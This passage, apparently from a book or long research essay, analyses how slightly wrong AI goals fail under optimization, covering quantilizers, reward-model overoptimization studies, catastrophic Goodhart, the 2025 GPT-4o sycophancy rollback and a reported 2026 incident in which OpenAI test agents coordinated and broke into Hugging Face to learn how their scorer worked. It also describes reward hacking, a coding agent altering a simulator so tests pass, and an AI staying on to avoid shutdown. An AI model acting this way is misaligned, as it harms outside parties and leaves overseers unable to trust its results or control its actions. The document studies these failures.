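|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 2% |

If an agent thinks meals matter twice as much as they should, people lose a fifth of the possible value. For them to lose nearly all of it, the agent has to be wrong by a factor of about a hundred, which few people would call a slight error. If *f* and *g* are weighted sums of bounded attributes, a small enough error in the weights keeps them close in every state, so the 2ε limit applies.

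### Choosing at random from the best options

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization and not rely on checks before release. One design they favour is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by its own goal and picks at random from, for example, the top 10 percent. Taylor meant it as a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

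On the railway, with all four settings equally likely, the top half of the agent's ranking consists of two settings: the crash and the two straight tracks. Choosing between them at random gives people an expected value of 0.45. This is far more than the 0.006 they get from the Boltzmann optimizer at power 50, but less than the 0.50 they would get if the agent ignored its goal and set the switches at random.

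The base distribution causes the trouble, because it puts a quarter of its weight on a crash. Suppose instead that the agent starts from the habits of human signallers, who send both trains straight 90 percent of the time, turn only train 2 in 7 percent of cases and only train 1 in 2.99 percent, and cause a crash in 0.01 percent. They average about 0.871. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth causes a crash once in a thousand times and otherwise sends both trains straight. Its average is higher, at about 0.899, but it causes crashes ten times as often as the signallers do.

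That factor of ten is the maximum. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general rule that an agent choosing from the top fraction *q* never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Taylor's guarantee similarly limits the expected cost of choosing from the top 10 percent to at most 10 times that of acting on the base distribution, and for the top 1 percent to at most 100 times.

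Even a limited increase matters if the agent acts often. Across a thousand pairs of trains, the signallers have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one crash, while the quantilizer has about a 63 percent chance. MIRI mentions repeated games as one setting where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

Quantilizers do much better in the world with a million ordinary states. The top 1 percent contains about 10,000 states, only one of which is the crash, so people get an expected value of about 0.895. The Boltzmann optimizer does worse than this at every power. Tom Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is high enough, and stays there. If it can do this and the observed reward is false in only a small fraction of states, it loses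 almost nothing in the long run. A goal that is wrong about very few states can therefore ruin a maximizer but hardly affect a quantilizer.

The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that the Boltzmann optimizer and the quantilizer can both come from maximizing a score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The Boltzmann optimizer's penalty depends on an average of the departures over all actions, and a high enough score can still make one rare action enormously more likely. The penalty for the quantilizer depends instead on the single largest departure.

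That restriction also makes a quantilizer less useful. The post gives the example of a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way people do. If its attempts to imitate people almost never produce a correct solution, a quantilizer based on those attempts will seldom produce one either, unless it chooses from such a small top fraction of them that it is nearly a maximizer. The same would apply to a cure that no human researcher was close to finding.

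The guarantee also depends on the direction of the error. Carey finds that quantilizers offer the best worst-case performance when the proxy can overrate actions without limit but underrate them only by a limited amount, provided the human demonstrations are good enough. The railway fits this description. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee.

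Carey's experiments used three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In Video Pinball, a maximizer learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in Hopper, where a simulated robot has to move forward, and only when they chose from the top 1 percent. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates the results.

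Nobody seems to have a good method for building a quantilizer on a larger scale. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one contributor liked the idea but said that how to train one is an open problem. If someone solved it, the near-miss argument's Hard optimization premise would be false wherever people used the result, though Fragility could still be true.

### Are catastrophic proxies likely?

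Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. They say the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people if the check is strict.

This brings back the problem that weakened the familiar argument for AI catastrophe, which is that a goal can be possible without being likely. The near-miss argument was supposed to avoid this problem by starting with goals that competent engineers might produce. But the theorems show only that some goals close to ours are terrible, so we again need a reason to expect engineers to produce one of those.

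An obvious way to estimate the probability is to assume that training favours simple goals. A simplicity prior formalises this assumption by giving higher probability to functions that shorter computer programs can produce. The proxy with the spike should then be less likely than *f* itself, because its program must also describe the spike.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. A follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, shows that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily close to 1 or 0. For example, we can change any language so that programs beginning with ten 1s run normally and all others output the same catastrophic proxy. The new language can still compute everything the old one could, but a program written by flipping coins now has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of producing the proxy. If those other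 programs output a harmless function instead, catastrophe becomes very unlikely.

Nobody would choose this language, and the result doesn't make catastrophe more likely in practice. But it means that an appeal to simplicity is weak until someone specifies which functions count as simple for a real training method. One reader of the post questioned whether simplicity is the right assumption, since a system trained on a huge amount of data may learn something about as complicated as the data.

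Simplicity priors depend on the choice of language. The usual response, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes, is that different priors converge with more data. That helps with prediction, but I doubt it helps here.

If a proxy differs from *f* only in states that never appear in the data, the two fit the data equally well, so no amount of such data changes which is more probable.

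A single spike is enough to change what an optimizer chooses, so even very rare errors matter when there are many states. If each of a million untested states had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being rated above every correctly rated state, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one such error. But training has no obvious tendency to put the spike at the worst state. If the railway agent had overrated the setting where only train 2 turns, people would have lost 0.2 and nobody would have been hurt.

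How reassuring this is depends on what a typical state is like. Most settings of a railway junction are tolerable, but if Carlsmith's extremal Goodhart is right, most possible arrangements of matter are worth almost nothing. In that case, a goal that wrongly rates a random state highest would be nearly as bad as one that wrongly rates the worst state highest.

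## A learned reward that is accurate but not exact

The theorems about catastrophic proxies leave open which goals training produces. Reward models are a good source of evidence on this. A reward model is a program that scores an AI's outputs roughly as people would. Developers use it as a proxy for human judgment, because asking a person about every output would be too slow, and optimize the AI for high scores.

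### From comparisons to a score

The usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the reward model to predict them. A standard formula turns a difference in scores into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

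If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people will pick A is about 73 percent. If A scores two points more, it is about 88 percent.

Two common ways to optimize for the scores are best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Optimization gets stronger as *n* grows or training continues.

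### A means mistaken for an end

Comparisons can mislead a reward model even when people choose carefully. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may hate it and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes that she likes the taste will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

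They then describe a tiny world in which a slight mistake of this kind leads to the worst possible result. We can think of its three states as a gold prospector searching, digging and getting gold. He spends most of his time searching, with a small chance at each step, say 1 in 100, of finding a place to dig. Digging is unpleasant, but if he chooses to go on, he gets gold at the next step and then has to start searching again. He can also choose to stay where he is while searching or digging, so he could dig forever without taking the gold.

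| State | True reward | Slightly wrong reward | Reward learned from one-step comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digging | −1 | 5 | 97 |
| Gold | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The best plan under the true reward is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average (100 of searching, one of digging and one of gold) and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An AI with the slightly wrong reward gets about 1.03 per step from the same plan, but 5 per step if it digs forever. So it digs forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible for any plan.

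This world is so sensitive because the AI can't reach the gold often but can repeat the step just before it any number of times. If the AI found a place to dig on every second step instead of every hundredth, a full cycle would earn it about 26 per step even under the wrong reward, so it would go for the gold.

The wrong reward is off by 6 in one state, which is small compared with the 100 for gold but large compared with the range of possible averages. Gold is so rare that the true average always lies between −1 and 0.97, and an error of 6 per step is about three times the width of that range. Cross and colleagues' guarantee for goals that are nearly right in every state still holds here, but it only limits people's loss to 12 per step, and they can't lose more than 2 anyway.

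The last column of the table shows why ordinary reward learning might produce such an error. People judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next. They would prefer a clip that ends with the prospector at a digging site to one that ends with him still searching, because they know gold is coming. The standard method assumes that they are judging only what the clip contains, so it assigns reward to the digging itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting point and there is unlimited data, the learned reward for a state equals its whole long-term value plus a constant. The learned reward for digging is therefore almost as high as the reward for finding gold.

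More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the method misinterprets the data. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the long-term value. In the prospector's world, a mixture with only about 2 percent long-term value is enough to keep the AI digging.

In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar when they used learned rewards to train agents to play Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model gave it reward for being about to succeed.

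Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to go one minute without washing their hands, then gradually longer. If the AI gets credit for each short abstention and loses the patient once they are cured, it may ask for one-minute abstentions indefinitely. They expect a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but the AI might then repeat some other intermediate step. In their most worrying case, people want an AI to shut down and the reward model gives credit for steps towards shutdown, so the AI may stay on to keep taking those steps.

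All of this supports part of the premise Error, because it identifies a mistake that a standard method would tend to make. It is weaker evidence for Fragility, because Marklund and colleagues chose the three-state world to be sensitive and left proving a similar result for a broad range of realistic environments to future work.

### Low error on the training data

Developers normally check a reward model on examples like the ones it learned from. It can do very well on this test and still be dangerous to optimize, because optimization changes which examples come up.

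Suppose a language model can give three kinds of answer. Honest answers are worth 0.8, answers with invented sources are worth 0.2, and abusive answers are worth 0. The reward model scores the honest and abusive answers correctly but gives answers with invented sources 0.9, because they look scholarly. If only 1 percent of the test answers have invented sources, the average error is 0.007. But if the language model optimizes for the score, it will invent sources every time, and the same reward model will have an average error of 0.7 on those answers.

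Fluri and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of the perils of optimizing learned rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this theory measures how badly things go by normalized regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible result divided by the gap between the best and worst possible results. In the example, normalized regret is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0) = 0.75, so three quarters of the achievable value is lost even though the average error on the test is less than one percent.

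Developers who noticed the invented sources could collect judgments on them and retrain the reward model. Low error on the first test is therefore a poor guarantee mainly when developers optimize hard before checking the outputs again.

### The rise and fall of a gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on how quickly optimization spoils a learned reward at OpenAI, and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring this with real people would have taken an enormous number of judgments, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

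The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models to score highly on these smaller reward models, which let them see how the gold score changed during optimization.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started. If *Q*(*x*) is the original probability of answer *x* and *P*(*x*) is the new one, then

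KL = sum of *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)) over all answers *x*.

A model that hasn't changed has a KL of 0. If a model used to give one answer half the time and now always gives it, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69. If it used to give that answer once in a thousand times, the KL is about 6.9. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL and found that two simple curves fit the gold score well:

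- Best-of-*n* sampling: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The next table shows the best-of-*n* curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Number of answers (*n*) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
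|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at *d* = 2, which takes 147 answers, and is gone at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million. After that, choosing by the reward model is worse than picking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's shape from experiments with up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, but beyond that it is an extrapolation.

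Optimizing against larger reward models did less damage. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. Lowering β in the table to 0.125 would double the peak, and the gain wouldn't disappear until *d* = 8, which would take about 10<sup>28</sup> answers. On these curves, a more accurate reward model only delays the fall, but the fall may then require more optimization than anyone could do.

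More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Making the language model larger changed surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. This is mildly reassuring about hard optimization, because the more capable model didn't exploit the reward model's errors any faster. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that a system capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern.

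Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of periodically training a new reward model on fresh judgments. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting a reinforcement learning run into *k* equal rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single run to *d* = 55 loses almost everything it gained, while four rounds covering the same distance gain about 19 points. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds get too short. Still, the calculation suggests that the fall depends heavily on not updating the proxy, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

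### What later measurements add

The curve also falls for some newer methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. Models often get high scores by writing long answers, but penalizing length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

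In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models and studied the effect of the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues hadn't been able to describe with a clean formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tried best-of-*n* sampling with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests.

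They found that the highest gold score anyone can reach before the decline grows very slowly, with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. To see why, suppose the gold scores of all possible answers follow a bell curve. With *M* comparisons, people can have judged at most 2*M* different answers, so optimization can do no better than the best of those. Even if every answer were relevant to every request, the best of 1,200 answers would be at most about 3.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 600,000 at most about 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

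This formula fit the results closely for all three sizes of reward model, and it still worked when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a formula with plain log *M* fit about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow dependence on *M*.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the allowed KL only in step with log *M*. Optimizing less than this wastes some of the data, and optimizing more risks a decline.

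However, their mathematical model also shows that a decline isn't inevitable. In their proof, an answer's proxy score is its expected gold score given the comparisons. An answer nobody has compared with anything gets an average score, however impressive it looks. If the assumptions behind the estimate are right, optimizing harder for this proxy never lowers the expected gold score, which stops rising when the information runs out. The gold score falls when a reward model gives high scores to unfamiliar answers without good evidence for them, so limited data alone doesn't explain the decline.

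Since 2022, researchers have used a larger gold model and found a usable rule for how much optimization a given amount of data supports. But a model still takes the place of human judges. Also, instead of training a language model by reinforcement learning, the 2026 experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and a method that reweights existing answers. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a gold model can't reveal the errors people make as judges, for instance when they prefer an answer that only seems to be what they wanted.

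### Light tails and heavy tails

Under some conditions, an imperfect reward does no lasting harm, however strongly it is optimized. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of true value and an error, and shows that whether optimization does lasting harm depends largely on how often the error is extreme.

An error is light-tailed if extreme values are extremely rare, as with height, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average. It is heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common, as with wealth, where some people have many thousands of times the average. More exactly, an error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows.

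Consider an AI that picks at random from all answers that score at least 10, where the score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose quality and error independently follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 10 then most likely has about 5 points of quality and 5 of error. If the required score is raised to 100, the average quality rises to about 50. Raising the required score therefore keeps improving the answers without limit, even though about half of each increase comes from error.

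Now suppose the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1 in *x*<sup>2</sup>, for any *x* above 1. An answer has about a 1 in 100 chance of getting at least 10 points from error alone, but less than a 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> chance of having at least 10 points of true quality. So almost every answer that scores at least 10 is an ordinary answer with a large error in its favor, and the average quality of these answers is about 0.2. If the AI requires a score of at least 100, average quality drops to about 0.02, and it keeps falling back towards 0 as the requirement rises.

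This is like hiring by exam with two different kinds of marking error. If every mark is off by a few points, the top candidates are probably good, though less good than their marks suggest. But if a computer fault occasionally adds thousands of points to someone's mark, the top candidate is someone whose mark the fault raised, regardless of ability.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing a high KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't reliably help when errors are heavy-tailed. In the second example, one answer in 100 million has an error greater than 10,000. An AI that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL of only about 0.01. The other 999 answers are no better than before. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets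 true quality rise without limit.

The researchers call the bad case "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning only that the optimized AI ends up no better than the original. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strange strings of text with very high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence from the original AI of more than 13. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and future reward models may be different.

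Light tails don't fully explain the result of Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gold score fell. They note that ordinary independent noise would only have slowed its rise. They think the score fell mainly because optimization took the answers outside the range the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

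The error is then no longer independent of quality. Suppose every extra page adds 1 point of error and lowers quality by half a point. The score goes up by half a point per page, so an AI that optimizes for it keeps adding pages and the answers get steadily worse, even if no single error is extreme.

Large errors in the learned reward can be harmless in the long run if they are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Even when an error is tiny on average, optimization can go almost entirely into increasing the error if it is heavy-tailed, or can make outcomes worse if the AI can increase the error by sacrificing quality. It is therefore more plausible that goals are fragile to particular kinds of error than to all slight errors.

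### From a lower score to a catastrophe

A falling gold score shows that the AI could have done better with less optimization. In the table with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-60,000 sampling is well past the peak but still gives better answers than no optimization. Even sampling 24 million answers only lowers the gold score to what it was with no optimization. To call an outcome catastrophic, we need to know how it compares with what people would have had without the AI, and how much they could lose.

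Marklund and colleagues make this point about normalized regret, which doesn't account for what people had to begin with. The AI that invented sources had a regret of 0.75, so its answers were worth 0.25. It helped people if they would otherwise have had answers worth 0.1, but did serious harm if they would have had answers worth 0.7.

They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a future that had nothing to do with their preferences, which is roughly a future without everything people have built up so far. An outcome is catastrophic to the extent that it falls from the first value towards the second:

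degree of catastrophe = (baseline value − actual value) ÷ (baseline value − orthogonal value)

Suppose the baseline value is 8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI that lowers value to 7.9 has done minor damage, such as breaking a vase, while one that lowers it to 1 has destroyed seven eighths of the value people had.

Their main example is a player of the building game *Minecraft* who has spent a long time on a city and then gets an AI assistant. Changing every block in the world at random would destroy the city, but the worst possible world would be even worse. For a player terrified of spiders, it might be a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has no particular reason to build such a city, so the researchers think the worst case is the wrong standard for accidents.

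The experiments on reward models show that harder optimization can turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one, but they can't show how much harm an AI would do if it were acting in the world. The gold score measures only the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and the AI can't destroy anything while it writes them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to fill this gap with theory. They grant that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed reward have been benign. Their example of a dangerous one is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety systems shut down equipment when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the limits that trigger a shutdown. It then changes the simulator so that the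 software still passes. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that wrote random code would be much safer, because nobody would accept its changes.

The paper's central theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a reward must contain for a very capable agent to optimize it safely. The minimum rises as safe outcomes get rarer and as any particular outcome gets less likely to be achievable, because the reward then has to identify many safe alternatives. In a simple version of the model, suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, and people want the agent to choose a safe one at least half the time. The reward must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up.

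The researchers have far larger numbers in mind. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives a minimum on that scale only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. But that assumption is very close to Fragility itself, so the theorem supports the near-miss argument mostly for people who already think nearly all achievable futures are bad.

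The researchers also prove that limited optimization can still help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the agent's default options are better than others, then however little information people provide, some reward based on it will improve on the starting point, as long as the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. This is an existence result like those of Cross and colleagues, but with a favorable conclusion. It doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model will help.

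The theorem's most questionable assumption is that learning the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. The researchers relax it by sorting outcomes into groups and giving every outcome in a group the same value. They expect this to make little difference, because if one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. But learning the value of one group still tells you nothing about the others, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize much more widely. For example, a person's objection to a faked safety test at a power station is also some evidence about faked tests in hospitals. Experiments are needed to find out how much a reward model learns from such an objection.

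## A flattering chatbot in 2025 and the Hugging Face attack in 2026

Flawed rewards have also caused trouble outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In both cases, the aim was close to what OpenAI wanted.

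### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to give GPT-4o a default personality that felt more intuitive and worked well across many tasks. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's guidelines for its models discourage flattery, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

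A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this probably happened. During training, several signals rate each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the developers choose how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

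It described this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and these changes may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the candid reply 6 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the candid reply scores 8 − 2*w* and the flattering one 5 + 4*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above 0.5. If *w* starts at 0.4, any one change that adds 0.05 leaves the candid reply ahead. Three such changes together raise *w* to 0.55, and a model that always picks the higher-scoring reply then flatters every time.

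So a small error in a goal can change behaviour suddenly. But the damage in this example is moderate, because the flattering reply scores 5 points instead of 8 on the main signal.

### Why the checks missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

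The trial with users was a poor check on this error because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The staff's unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on those ratings, but it was vague and conflicted with the trial results.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

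The episode is good evidence for Error, since a leading developer with several kinds of tests still released a model that pursued the wrong thing. It is weaker evidence against Control, because although people corrected the model quickly, a chatbot that only writes replies can do little to stop them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says a sycophantic model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which makes GPT-4o sound more ambitious than it was. OpenAI's two accounts describe a model that wrote more agreeable replies, and they don't suggest that it sought approval in any other way.

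### A test with impossible tasks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched much more widely. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The fullest accounts of the attack are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour.

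OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and one another.

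Several slightly different aims were involved:

| | Aim |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI wanted | An honest measurement of whether the model could exploit the specified weakness |
| What the scorer rewarded | The right flag, however the agent got it |
| What the agents thought it rewarded | The right flag, with a record showing that the agent had used the specified weakness |

An agent can satisfy all of these aims by doing a task properly, provided the task is possible. If it is impossible, an agent that wants to give an honest measurement should say so, while one that wants a pass has to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent of them. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. The aims therefore conflicted on a minority of tasks, and most of the trouble started with those tasks, much as the near-miss argument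 would predict.

On July 8, some agents discovered they could leave messages for other agents on a shared software service. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. According to METR, they could have got perfect scores by submitting these flags, because OpenAI didn't check how an agent obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to examine their records, so they spent the next few days trying to get round that check.

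About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems, obtained private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. METR thinks the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked, since many were already confident their tasks had no solution. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would help them understand the scorer.

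METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' work. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. These figures are rough. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on AI agents to classify it and didn't check their classifications in detail. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

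The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in getting hold of credentials or shared infrastructure, even though they only had to pass a test. This fits the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others, so "pass the test" doesn't fully describe what they were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, and METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to improvised channels. Their behavior looks more like the result of several habits that training had encouraged, and that happened to support each other, than of a single mistaken goal.

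### Knowing that it was out of bounds

METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. A few hesitated on ethical grounds. One decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

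These agents resemble the hospital AI that understands the ethics of consent but isn't moved by it. Their behavior gives some support to Persistence, because recognizing that people would object rarely changed what an agent did. However, the premise is about what happens to a goal as an AI becomes more capable, and the attack lasted only a few days.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack. The company had fixed most of the loopholes it knew about, but said the boundary between cheating and acceptable behaviour was hard to draw because people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts.

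It also found that agents were more likely to join the message board or the attack when their tasks were harder and they reasoned for longer. This supports the idea that a harder search turns up more extreme options. An agent that had given up on an impossible task after an hour would have been less useful on difficult tasks, but it would probably never have reached Hugging Face.

The attack is therefore strong evidence for Error. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

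### How people stopped the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as this timeline from the two reports shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym, but the team on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
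| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared software service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
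| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and stopped the ExploitGym tests |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

People corrected the problem with ordinary measures such as cancelling credentials and switching off the test. Some agents were stuck when they lost access. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. The agents were far from being able to decide the outcome regardless of what people did.

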